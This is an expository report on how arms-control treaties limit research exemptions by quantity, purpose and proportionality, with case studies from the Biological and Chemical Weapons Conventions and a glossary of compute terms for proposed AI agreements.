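# Quantity and Proportionality Limits on Research Exemptions in Treaties

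## Why treaties that ban an activity also permit some of it for research

A research exemption is a treaty clause that permits, for research, something the treaty otherwise bans or restricts. Many arms-control treaties contain one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but lets laboratories keep dangerous microbes for peaceful work. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets its members make small amounts of nerve agent, and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 lets a state keep some landmines when it destroys the rest. The main whaling treaty, signed in 1946, lets a government license its ships to kill whales for science. Negotiators of the nuclear test bans and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme similarly had to decide how much experimenting to allow.

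In all these cases the permitted work is much like the banned work, using the same materials and often the same skills. The two tend to differ in scale, since a laboratory can work with grams of nerve agent while an army needs tonnes. Drafters have therefore often used quantity to tell them apart. Some set a numerical limit, while others required only that the amount be justified or necessary and left the meaning of those words to be argued later.

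### What the exemptions are for

The most direct reason for an exemption is that people who defend against a weapon usually need some of it. Vaccine makers need the pathogen, and makers of mine detectors need mines. Goldblat (1997) reports in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the treaty's negotiators meant the exemption to cover medical work (diagnosis, therapy and immunisation) and protective equipment (masks, clothing, air and water filters, warning devices and decontamination equipment). They did not mean it to allow holding germs for deterrence or retaliation.

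The need can be small and specific. Cambodia (2012) told other members of the Mine Ban Treaty that it wanted around 85 mines for a site where it would test and accredit detection dogs. It had removed and destroyed the fuzes of all the mines in its training programmes, so none of them could work as a weapon.

A second reason is the difficulty of enforcement. Goldblat notes that the Biological Weapons Convention does not restrict research, and suggests that this may be because research for civilian purposes is hard to distinguish from research for military purposes. A ban on research would have been nearly impossible to enforce.

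Goose (2024), who directed arms campaigns at Human Rights Watch, argued in *Presentation to Mine Ban Treaty Seminar on Alternatives to Using Live Antipersonnel* that research and training require no live mines, because technical developments since the 1990s had removed any need for them. Goose also argued that the treaty's exemption does harm. Campaigners struggle to explain to the public why more than 60 members of a total ban still hold more than 120,000 mines, and thieves or armies could obtain and use those mines. Cambodia's practice supports Goose on training, but the case is less clear for detector research, since a metal detector may respond differently to a mine without its fuze.

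### Three tests and one laboratory

Drafters limit exemptions in three main ways. A purpose test makes an activity lawful or unlawful according to what it is for. A quantity cap sets a fixed numerical limit on the permitted activity, whatever its purpose. A proportionality test is a judgement of whether the scale of an activity is reasonable for its stated aim, with no number fixed in advance.

A quantity cap and a proportionality limit can allow very different amounts. Suppose a treaty bans a toxin, and a state laboratory keeps some of it to test filters for gas masks. Each test uses half a gram and the laboratory runs 200 tests a year, so it needs 100 grams a year. A licensed supplier can deliver more within weeks. If the treaty sets a cap of 500 grams per laboratory, the laboratory could still hold five years' supply.

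| What the laboratory does | Purpose test | Cap of 500 g | Proportionality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 400 g for its filter tests | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful: four years' supply, with no need to store it |
| Holds 800 g for one trial of a filter system for a whole building, which will use all of it | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Holds 20 g, supposedly for filter tests, and uses it to develop a spray weapon | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful, if the judges believe the stated aim |

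Here the cap stops a useful trial and lets a weapons project through. The purpose test rules out the weapons project, but only if somebody finds out about it, which is the standing weakness of purpose tests. As Goldblat remarks of the Biological Weapons Convention, nobody can verify intentions, hostile or not. Inspectors can measure quantities, however, so even where a treaty's test is purpose, the amount tends to come back in as evidence. An inspector who found 400 grams in a laboratory that uses 100 a year would wonder what the other 300 were for. The proportionality test makes that suspicion a legal ground of its own, but it mostly leaves the stated aim unquestioned, which is why the 20 grams pass.

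### What a number can count

A limit of "no more than 500 grams" is incomplete unless it specifies whether it is a stock limit, on what a laboratory holds at any moment, or a flow limit, on what it makes or acquires over a period. A laboratory that uses up and replaces 400 grams every month stays within a 500-gram stock limit while using 4.8 kilograms a year. Under a flow limit of 100 grams a year and no stock limit, a laboratory that runs no tests can accumulate a kilogram in ten years. The limit that matters depends on the source of the harm, which is mostly the stock for stored weapons but the flow for whaling, where the harm is the number of whales killed each season.

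A treaty must also specify whether the cap applies to each facility or to the state as a whole. If it applies to each facility, a state with ten laboratories may hold five kilograms in total and can raise that by opening an eleventh. If it applies to the state, the total is fixed and the government has to divide it among its laboratories. The per-state cap is tighter but harder to check, because an inspector who visits one building learns only what that building holds.

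Some numbers in treaties are declaration thresholds rather than caps. Above such a threshold, a state must report an activity or open it to inspection, but the activity is still allowed. With a declaration threshold of 100 grams and a cap of 500 grams, our laboratory could lawfully hold 400 grams if it declared them. Inspectors use the threshold to decide where to look. A duty to declare can also exist without a quantity. For example, the information exchanges under the Biological Weapons Convention include a declaration of licensed vaccine plants, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

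### Breakout and splitting

A state can abuse an exemption by growing out of it suddenly or by staying under its limits on paper.

Breakout is a quick move from permitted activity to the banned result, before others can respond. Suppose a usable weapon takes 5 kilograms of a toxin and a state can make 100 grams a week. If the state already holds 4 kilograms for research, it is ten weeks from a weapon. If it holds 500 grams, it is 45 weeks away, or 90 weeks if the treaty also halves its production equipment. These limits don't make the weapon impossible, but they give other governments time to notice and respond.

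Negotiators can base a cap on how much legitimate research uses or on how much would bring someone too close to having a weapon. If the dangerous amount is far above the amount research needs, any cap between the two will work. If research needs 800 grams and 500 grams make a weapon, no cap can both allow the research and prevent the weapon, so negotiators need some other kind of control. Biological agents pose a different problem. Goldblat points out that a few people can produce large quantities of potent toxic agents quickly and in places that are hard to find, so a small lawful stock gives little assurance about how much there will be next month.

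Splitting means dividing an activity into parts so that each part stays under a limit. A state with 4 kilograms of a toxin could keep 400 grams in each of ten laboratories. It could also spread purchases over several years to stay under an annual limit, or hold two slightly different toxins if each has its own cap. The usual remedy is to add up everything that belongs to one programme, but someone then has to judge what counts as one programme, because a numerical limit doesn't define it.

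### Rules and standards

Legal theorists describe the choice between a number and a judgement as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. Likewise, a quantity cap is a rule and a proportionality test is a standard. A purpose test is a rule if the treaty lists the permitted purposes, and a standard if it only requires that they be peaceful.

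*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), the usual source on this choice, is an economic analysis of when each form is more efficient. A rule typically takes more work to create, because the lawmaker has to decide what it requires before anyone acts. A standard takes more work to use, because each person subject to it has to guess what it requires and a judge has to work it out again afterwards. For the toxin treaty, a cap means that negotiators must study filter testing carefully once. A proportionality test lets them skip that study, but every laboratory and inspector then has to do part of it. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard if they can easily find out how the rule applies to them, since the content of a standard may be settled only after they have acted.

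*Rules and Standards in International Law* (Bodansky 2003, preliminary draft) extends the analysis to treaties. Rules are worthwhile when similar cases recur, but when cases are rare and dissimilar, it may be more efficient to decide them one at a time. A numerical cap makes sense if a hundred laboratories test filters in the same way, but a cap written for those tests doesn't suit the one-off trial with the whole building. In Bodansky's terms, the cap is over-inclusive for that trial, which it would wrongly forbid, just as a speed limit is over-inclusive for an ambulance. It is under-inclusive for the 20-gram weapons project, which it would wrongly allow, just as a ban on cars in a park is under-inclusive if it omits motorcycles.

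Bodansky also describes how lawmakers choose between rules and standards in practice. They lean towards rules when they distrust whoever will interpret the text, and towards standards when they lack information or cannot agree. One of his examples is the 1992 climate convention. Its members undertook to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not specify a greenhouse gas concentration, partly because the science could not yet support a figure and partly because they would never have agreed on one. Negotiators of a research exemption have reasons to want both forms. They are often rivals, so they would like a hard number. But each knows little about the others' research needs, and treaties generally require every party's consent, so vague wording is easier to get signed.

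The distinction between rules and standards also blurs with use. Bodansky notes that rules pick up exceptions that call for judgement, while standards harden as decided cases accumulate. The effect of a numerical limit also depends on how the treaty defines what is counted. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) asked 450 lawyers and law students whether a new satellite counted towards an imaginary treaty's limit of 1,000 "restricted" satellites per country. The limit was the same for everyone, but some participants read a specific technical definition of "restricted" and others a more general one. When the satellite had a kind of orbit that the drafters had not foreseen, readers of the technical definition tended to advise that it did not count, while readers of the general one tended to count it. The direction of the advice changed little when the client was a government that badly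 wanted the satellite rather than a neutral registry. However, only prize money was at stake, not national security, so real government lawyers may bend further to suit their clients.

### Who has to prove what

Under a quantity cap, an accuser can prove a violation with a measurement alone. The laboratory does not have to give its reasons, and they would not excuse a violation. This is simple when the amount can be measured, but that is not always possible. Goldblat considers the kind of material accounting that works in some arms-control agreements impracticable for biological agents.

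Under a purpose test, the accuser has to show what the holder intends, and the holder can plausibly claim to be working on vaccines. Drafters can try to shift the burden of proof by requiring the holder to justify what it keeps. The Biological Weapons Convention formally does this, but Goldblat found the requirement weak because members had never agreed what quantities were justified for which purposes and did not have to declare what they held. A member that wants to complain to the UN Security Council must supply its own evidence, which few states have the means to collect.

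Under a proportionality test, the holder would naturally show its calculation, for example that 200 tests at half a gram each require 100 grams. A critic can then argue that 50 tests would be enough or that a harmless substitute would work. If the treaty does not require the holder to show its calculation, critics have to infer it from the holder's behaviour. This has happened with landmines, of which treaty members may keep only the minimum they need. Human Rights Watch's *Mines Retained for Training (Article 3)* (2007) reported campaigners' concern that many members held more than that and did not use them for the permitted work. Goose argues that states reporting no mines consumed year after year are in effect keeping a stockpile, which the treaty forbids. This is a fair ground for suspicion but not proof, because a mine kept in a box at a dog-testing site can be in use for years without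 being consumed.

### Terms for the AI cases

The newest texts that try to limit research by amount are draft agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), which set their limits in terms of computation. The scale of AI training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. A training run is a computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns patterns from a large amount of text or other data. Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. A limit on H100-equivalents is a stock limit on equipment, while a limit on FLOP restricts the computation done with it. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations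 a second at best, so a thousand of them running at full speed for 100 days would perform a little under 10^25.

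## How the Biological Weapons Convention limits quantity without a number

The Biological Weapons Convention restricts how much of a germ or toxin a state may hold without giving a figure. Article I bans agents "of types and in quantities" that lack a justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Those words also serve as the research exemption. The ban doesn't cover anything with a peaceful justification, so the drafters needed no separate clause for laboratories.

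### Article I, phrase by phrase

In Article I, members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the items it covers. These verbs apply to production and acquisition as well as stocks. The list doesn't include research, but a laboratory that studies a microbe has to grow or keep some of it, which counts as producing or retaining it. Article I therefore applies to research through the materials used.

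Article I covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". It does not list dangerous species, so it applies equally to an organism engineered fifty years after it was written. It is also broad enough to cover brewer's yeast and the microbes on a hospital swab, and only its words about type and quantity separate these from weapons.

The type and quantity of an agent are evidence of its purpose. A veterinary institute in a cattle-farming country has an obvious use for foot-and-mouth virus, while an army laboratory in a country with few cattle would need to explain why it had the virus. A few vials of anthrax bacteria are consistent with a vaccine project, but a few hundred litres probably aren't. Neither type nor quantity is conclusive, since an unusual project can need an unusual agent or a large amount of a common one.

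Read literally, the phrase lets a lawyer argue that a state breaks the rule only if the type and the quantity both lack justification. A state could then hold tonnes of anthrax bacteria, because vaccine research justifies the type. Diplomats closed this gap in a draft definition of the banned weapons, printed in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997), which exempted agents only if their types and their quantities both suited a permitted purpose. The 1972 negotiators surely meant the same thing.

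"Prophylactic" and "protective" cover the medical work and protective equipment that the negotiators had in mind, but "other peaceful purposes" is open-ended. A proposal in the *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) would have specified these as industrial, agricultural, veterinary, research, medical and pharmaceutical purposes. This would have permitted research by name, without any condition on its subject.

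The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", including in war. It doesn't mention quantity and makes no exception for protective work, so even a single germ bomb designed for hostile use is unlawful.

The article also doesn't specify who must supply the justification or who must accept it. The holder's burden of proof is therefore weak, as Goldblat found. In a 2002 dispute over Cuba, for example, neither side had to prove its claims, and neither did. John Bolton, a senior US State Department official, accused Cuba of running a limited offensive programme but offered no evidence. Fidel Castro replied that Cuba's institutes were open to visitors. A private American group then toured nine sites. According to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*,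 a paper on the Federation of American Scientists website, the group saw only five of the eleven institutes Cuba had listed and missed two that had high-containment laboratories. The United States had never used the convention's own procedures for such complaints.

### From the British draft to the 1972 text

Britain submitted the first draft in Geneva on 10 July 1969. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told Parliament the same day that it would ban the production and possession of biological agents as well as their use (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). The draft went further than the final treaty in one respect, because states would have promised not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at producing the banned agents, as FAS reports. An earlier British working paper had proposed opening suspicious research to health authorities, international investigation and, as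 far as possible, the public.

Britain's draft proposed to ban a kind of research without inspections or any other means of finding out who was doing it. George Thomson, a colleague of Foreign Secretary Michael Stewart, explained in a written answer in Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee (Draft Treaty)* that inspection would have to be so intrusive that many states would find it politically unacceptable.

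The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the text that governments eventually accepted left out the word "research". They may have had several reasons, but American policy suggests an obvious one. In November 1969 the Nixon administration confined the US programme to defensive research, but still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to work out what defences to build. According to the study behind the decision, even a purely defensive programme would require some offensive work. A ban on research aimed at production would have come close to prohibiting that work.

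The limit on types and quantities also changed. A Soviet-bloc draft of 1971 covered agents whose types and amounts were not designed for preventing disease or for other peaceful ends. A draft Article I in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972* has "no justification" instead, which moved the clause some way from a purpose test towards a proportionality test. This matters for proving a violation, because an outsider can assess whether a stock is justified by comparing it with the work it supposedly serves, while what it is designed for depends on its owner's intent.

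That draft permitted "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes". The final text added "protective", which covered military laboratories working on masks and detectors. It also added the phrase about origin and method of production, so a state cannot argue that a toxin made by chemical synthesis is not biological. Britain had by then agreed that the treaty should cover toxins, as Hansard's *Biological Weapons (Toxins)* records for 1970.

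### Why a number would not have worked

A numerical limit would be of little use in the Biological Weapons Convention, because the treaty has no inspectors to measure quantities. The amounts needed for peaceful work also vary enormously, from a single vial in a reference collection to the large tanks of a vaccine plant. A cap high enough for vaccine plants would place almost no limit on a small defence laboratory.

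A further difficulty is that living agents multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour increases 1,024 times in five hours and about a million times in ten. One milligram could become a kilogram overnight, given enough nutrient and a large enough tank, though growth in a real tank slows as the nutrient runs out. The Chemical Weapons Convention could set a limit of one tonne partly because a store of nerve agent does not grow. A cap on a stock of bacteria would have almost no effect on how quickly a weapon could be made, because that depends much more on tanks, nutrient and skill than on the starting amount. Toxins don't multiply, though the bacteria that produce many of them do.

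In 2001 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group in Germany, accused German military laboratories of keeping "stocks" of biological agents because they held samples that they could grow into large quantities. FAS rightly rejects this argument, which would make every hospital's culture collection a weapons stockpile. A seed stock shows that a state could make more, but so could any country with a competent microbiology department.

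### The dispute over threshold quantities

Governments returned to the question of numerical limits in the 1990s. After members learned that several states had run secret weapons programmes, a special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol on verification. Under its mandate, the group had to consider definitions and objective criteria, including lists of agents and "their threshold quantities". Negotiations began in January 1995, and in successive drafts negotiators put square brackets around any text that some delegation had not accepted.

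The article on thresholds in the 1997 draft protocol had only two paragraphs, both in brackets, and they contradicted each other. One would have let each state store fixed quantities of listed agents at a facility for developing and testing defences. The other rejected thresholds as an attempt to narrow Article I and as having "no value" for the protocol.

The supporters had a method for calculating the quantities. Since a gram of one agent can be far more dangerous than a gram of another, they counted in effective doses, meaning the amount that affects half of a group of test animals. Negotiators would agree on three values for a reference agent: its effective dose *a*, the concentration *b* that a laboratory can really achieve (in cells per millilitre), and the maximum weight *d* that a facility may hold, in kilograms. The permitted number of doses would be

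K = d × 1000 × b / a

For any other material, with effective dose ED50 and concentration C, the permitted weight would be

M = K × ED50 / (C × 1000)

A facility could therefore hold twice the weight of a preparation that was half as concentrated. The draft also included a worked example for botulinum toxin, which assumed an effective dose of 100 micrograms, an allowance of 300 doses per facility and a solution containing 10 micrograms per millilitre. The facility could then keep 300 × 100 / (10 × 1000) = 3 kilograms, which is three litres of very dilute solution containing 30 milligrams of toxin. A separate proposal in the same draft would have required states to declare any holding of botulinum toxin above 5 milligrams.

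The arithmetic is sound and makes different agents comparable, but it only converts one allowance into another. Negotiators still had to agree on the original allowance, whether the weight *d* or the 300 doses, and the draft had no method for deriving it from what defensive research needs. The size of a dose also depends on the route of injection. For Rift Valley fever virus, the draft's table listed 0.03 units for mice injected in the brain and 3 units for mice injected in the abdomen, so the same vial holds a hundred times more doses by the first measure than by the second.

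By early 2000 the proposals had grown into four separate thresholds, which appear in the *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000).

| Threshold | What it counted | What happened above it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Material containing an agent, stored at a defence facility | Annual declaration, as a yes or no |
| Upper | The same | Not allowed |
| Total | Amount received or produced at a facility in the previous year | Accounting and annual declaration |
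| Current | Amount stored at a facility now | Accounting and immediate notification |

Only the upper threshold was a cap. The other three were declaration thresholds, with the lower and current thresholds applying to a stock and the total threshold to a flow. Together, the four would have covered most of the weaknesses of a single number, but none had a value yet, and delegations had not discussed the total and current thresholds for four consecutive sessions.

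Russia was the main advocate of thresholds, and Western governments were mostly against them. The group's reports set out the arguments without naming countries. Opponents argued that nobody can define a peaceful quantity without considering the circumstances of its use. They feared that a state could hide offensive work behind a threshold meant for defence. They also pointed out that a facility could stay within its threshold and then exceed it within hours, so a low figure would give a false picture of its activities. Even a tiny amount, they added, violates the convention if its purpose is hostile. Supporters replied that a verification system needs thresholds, that the mandate mentions them, and that thresholds would not change the scope of Article I.

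The supporters were right in principle about scope, since a protocol could require a state both to stay under a number and to justify what it holds, so that a small hostile stock remained unlawful. But the proposal's wording was that each state "can store" the established quantities, which is a permission. A government caught with 25 milligrams of toxin under a 30-milligram threshold could have pointed to that wording and declined to explain further. Better drafting could have removed this problem, but inspectors would probably still tend to stop asking questions once a state was under the number.

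The proposal had another weakness, which opponents emphasized less. Its limits on stored material did not cover quantities in day-to-day work or in the production of medical preparations. This exclusion was sensible for vaccine makers, but it would have let a facility remove material from the count by using it or claiming to use it.

A similar dispute delayed the definitions. Some delegations argued that defining the terms of Article I would amend the convention without following its amendment procedure. Others considered definitions essential because inspectors would otherwise have nothing to check against. By 2000, according to Arms Control Today, the group still disagreed over which terms needed defining and what role thresholds should play.

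Numerical thresholds were easier to apply to equipment and staff time than to microbes, which multiply. Several of the draft's proposals would have made states declare sites with fermenters (the tanks in which microbes grow) above a total of 100 litres, or in some versions 1,000. In 1993 Russia's foreign intelligence service listed single fermenters above 50 litres, or a total above 200, among the signs of a weapons programme, and a US military list from the same year put the figure for large fermenters at 500 litres. The 1999 proposals also measured defence programmes in staff time, with four person-years of scientific work a year among the suggested triggers for declaring a facility. The proposed thresholds would have determined only what states had to declare, not what they were allowed to do. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, made a simpler recommendation, that states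 declare every year the scale on which they produced agents and toxins for peaceful purposes. Other governments could then have compared those quantities with the stated work and judged for themselves.

The talks ended without agreement on any of this. By February 2001 the group had met for 59 weeks. *Pressure Mounts at Protocol Negotiations* (Rissanen 2001) reports that its latest two-week session had removed only about three dozen pairs of brackets. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, was preparing his own compromise text. In July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that he promised "other ideas and different approaches" without describing them. In December, on the last afternoon of the convention's review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference broke up.

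Thresholds alone didn't cause the protocol to fail, since export controls and inspections were at least as divisive. Mahley later gave a related explanation, calling the Chemical Weapons Convention an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations because many Western delegations had treated it as their model (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025).

### Iraq's growth medium

The most persuasive quantitative evidence against a biological programme concerned growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories culture bacteria. No treaty limits growth medium, which is harmless and which hospitals use to identify infections, but a weapons programme needs it in bulk. Unlike the bacteria, it does not reproduce, so an outsider can add up the amount.

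After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent inspectors, the UN Special Commission, to find and dismantle Iraq's weapons programmes. The commission reported in 1995 that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium around 1988. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosis in hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes was at least a 195-year supply. Medium keeps for only a few years. Even if it kept for five, the hospitals could have used at most a tonne before the rest spoiled.

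The inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes of the medium, enough to supply hospitals for another 85 years. Iraq maintained that it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where it was lost in the unrest after the war. The commission concluded that Iraq had probably bought its materials at least partly to produce agents for weapons. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin at a plant it had passed off as civilian.

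This was in effect a proportionality test. The inspectors calculated what Iraq's stated purpose required and compared the result with the imports, so they did not need to find any germs. A surplus of 50 per cent would have proved nothing, but this gap was so large that errors in the estimates hardly mattered. Even if the hospitals had used five times as much as estimated, the imports would still have covered nearly 40 years.

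Conditions were also unusually favourable. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disclose its programmes, so the burden of explanation lay on Iraq, and foreign suppliers had sales records that Iraq couldn't alter. Joining the Biological Weapons Convention does not by itself put a state in that position. (Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, as the ceasefire terms required.) The tonnage was strong evidence that Iraq had lied about the purpose, but it could not show whether Iraq had a working weapon. UNIDIR (2000), the UN's disarmament research institute, cautions that even certainty about a programme or a stockpile does not necessarily reveal what its owner can do with it.

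### The American projects of 2001

In September 2001, a few weeks after Washington rejected the protocol, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to scatter germs, without filling them with live agent. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had used it to make about a kilogram of a harmless anthrax substitute. Another Pentagon agency planned to make a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine would work against it.

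No threshold the Ad Hoc Group discussed would have covered any of the three projects. The bomblets held no live agent, the factory's product was harmless, and a vaccine test needs very little of the altered strain. The dispute was about type and purpose. The government maintained that all three projects were defensive, because a country has to understand a threat to protect itself from it. This was consistent with the 1969 policy, which allowed research into offensive aspects.

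Critics drew the line differently. FAS cites a doctoral thesis on the American decisions of 1969 to 1972 that lists activities a defensive programme cannot easily justify, including developing munitions and their delivery vehicles, making organisms more harmful, and developing ways to produce and store agents. Each of the three projects came close to one of these activities.

The case against the bomblets is the strongest of the three. They fall under the second paragraph of Article I, which has no exception for protective work, and a faithful copy of a germ bomb has the same design as the original. The United States has to answer that "designed" refers to the intentions of the people who built the copy, who wanted to measure it. That reading is possible, but it would let any state build germ bombs as long as it said it was studying them. The altered strain falls under the first paragraph.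 Testing a vaccine is about as clear a protective purpose as there is, though outsiders would have to trust that it was the only purpose. The factory is the easiest to defend because its product was harmless.

A German case from the same year shows that judging an agent's purpose from its type can require background knowledge. The Sunshine Project also accused the German laboratories of inserting an antibiotic-resistance gene into the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease that weapons programmes had studied. A drug-resistant pathogen looks like a weapon, but FAS found that the strain had come from a Swedish laboratory with the genes already in it, that researchers routinely use such genes as markers, and that the antibiotics concerned were not the preferred ones for treating tularemia.

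Small quantities did not prevent suspicion either. In 2002 the *New York Times* reported an American accusation that Cuba was producing "small quantities of germs". FAS points out that the United States had been producing small quantities of anthrax since 1969. The two programmes may well have differed in purpose, but no one could tell that from the amounts.

### Verification talks since 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the convention. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes proposals for a verification mechanism in 2023, when Russia used every forum on biological weapons to press its allegations about Western "biolabs". Members had hoped that the working group would finish by the end of 2025, but by then it had not agreed on a verification system. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN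 General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Such a system would still need some measure of which holdings are justified.

As of 2026, the convention has 190 members and still no inspectorate. None of the texts its members have agreed on sets a quantity for any agent or toxin. Governments that want to resume the old negotiation would bring thresholds back, because the 1994 mandate names them. Thresholds would then face the same objections as before, since bacteria multiply in hours.

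## How the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a one-tonne limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemical agents for research and a few related purposes, and to acquire up to one tonne a year. Its drafters also kept the idea behind Article I of the biological convention, that a state must be able to justify the types and quantities it holds. A state that cannot do so breaks the rules even if it holds far less than a tonne.

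The limit applies only to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled of the treaty's three lists of chemicals. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, mustard gas, the toxins ricin and saxitoxin, and several ingredients one step away from a finished agent. The *Annexure on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, gives the grounds for listing a chemical, such as whether a state has made or used it as a weapon, whether it closely resembles a chemical already on the list, and whether it has any real peaceful use.

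Schedule 1 chemicals have so few peaceful uses that a low cap on them barely affects industry. In 2017 members traded about 442,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals and 10,000 tonnes of Schedule 2, but less than a third of a gram of Schedule 1. These figures come from *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), published by the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A one-tonne cap on Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals would have shut down whole industries, so the treaty relies mostly on declaration thresholds for those.

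### Four conditions

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* reproduces the rules, which form Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex. A state may not produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use a Schedule 1 chemical unless it meets four conditions:

1. The chemical serves research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
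2. Types and quantities are "strictly limited to those which can be justified" for such purposes.
3. The state's total holding for these purposes is never more than one tonne.
4. The state acquires no more than one tonne in total in any year, counting production, imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks.

These are, in order, a purpose test, a proportionality test, a stock limit and a flow limit, and a state must meet all four. If its defence laboratory uses two kilograms of sarin a year to test gas masks, a store of 600 kilograms is a breach even though it is under a tonne, because the state cannot justify a 300-year supply.

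The stock limit and the flow limit each restrict what the other would allow. Together, they let a state use at most two tonnes in one year, and only if it starts the year with a full tonne in store and ends it with none.

Both limits apply to the state's total across all Schedule 1 chemicals. A government cannot get around them by dividing its stock among ten laboratories or by holding half a tonne each of sarin, VX and mustard gas. The total includes Schedule 1 ingredients, so a government also cannot keep a separate tonne of a chemical that becomes sarin in one reaction. Because the limits count weight regardless of toxicity, a kilogram of VX uses up as much of the allowance as a kilogram of mustard gas, though VX kills in far smaller doses. Counting by weight spared the negotiators the disputes over effective doses that later occupied the talks on biological weapons.

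### From the main facility to the laboratory bench

The annex then restricts where a state may make these chemicals. The restrictions come in tiers that get lighter as the amounts get smaller, and a limit on computation could use the same design.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "single small-scale facility", one per state | All four | The state's one tonne, plus limits on reactor size | Yes |
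| One further facility | Protective only | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other facilities, any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories, any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

On a literal reading, a laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams falls in neither of the last two tiers, probably because of loose drafting.

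At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These rules limit how fast a state could make a weapon, which a limit on stock cannot do, but they are fairly loose. If filling every vessel once yielded 100 kilograms of agent, ten rounds would produce the year's lawful tonne, and a crew that ignored the limit and ran one round a day for 300 days a year could make 30 tonnes. That is a serious amount, though matching the old American stockpile at that rate would take more than 900 years. The 500-litre total excludes vessels of five litres or less, so the facility could have any number of them, but making tonnes of nerve agent in flasks would be slow and dangerous.

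The annex restricts protective work most tightly, although protection is the most obvious reason to have an exemption. The people who test masks and detectors against real agents often work for the military, and their skills are close to those needed for a weapons programme. A state may therefore produce agents for protection in only two places, and it must declare both. By contrast, a university may make 90 grams of sarin for medical research without telling the OPCW.

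How a laboratory describes its work therefore makes some difference. A chemist developing a nerve-agent antidote could call the work medical, which would exempt a small laboratory from declaration, or protective, which would make it unlawful to produce the agent there at all. The convention also does not limit the number of laboratories, so production could be split among them. A hundred laboratories making 99 grams each would produce 9.9 kilograms a year, and none would have to be declared. The amount would still count towards the state's one-tonne limit, but inspectors would have no reports from which to calculate the total.

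### What a state must report

A state must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins there and give the same notice of planned changes. For the single small-scale facility, it submits an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. It then files two reports a year on every facility in the top three tiers. One covers the past year and is due within 90 days of its end. The other covers the coming year and is due at least 90 days before it starts.

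For each chemical, the report on the past year lists how much the facility made and from which ingredients, how much it used and for what, and where it shipped any of it. It also gives the amount stored at the end of the year and the largest amount stored at any time during the year. Without the largest amount, a state could reduce its stock every December and appear to be within the limit.

The OPCW's inspectors check these reports on site and may install monitoring instruments. Under the annex, they must verify that the single small-scale facility has declared its quantities correctly and that the total doesn't exceed a tonne. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they must also verify that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted any of the material. The proportionality test is thus an explicit part of inspection at the smaller sites but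 not at the largest one. A state that kept 700 kilograms there without justification would still be in breach, but the inspectors' instructions at that facility are mainly to check the amounts.

### Where the figure came from

The treaty gives no reason for the one-tonne limit, and an account of how negotiators settled on it is hard to find. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide to the negotiations, lists several draft conventions from the 1970s and separate talks between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1976 to 1980. The figure may have come from any of these or from the later bargaining in Geneva.

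One tonne also appears in the treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which may help explain the limit. Members had to declare such plants and then destroy or convert them. India's law on the treaty, published by NACWC, repeats the definition, which excludes any facility with a production capacity below one tonne. Another clause uses the same amount to identify chemicals with no significant peaceful use.

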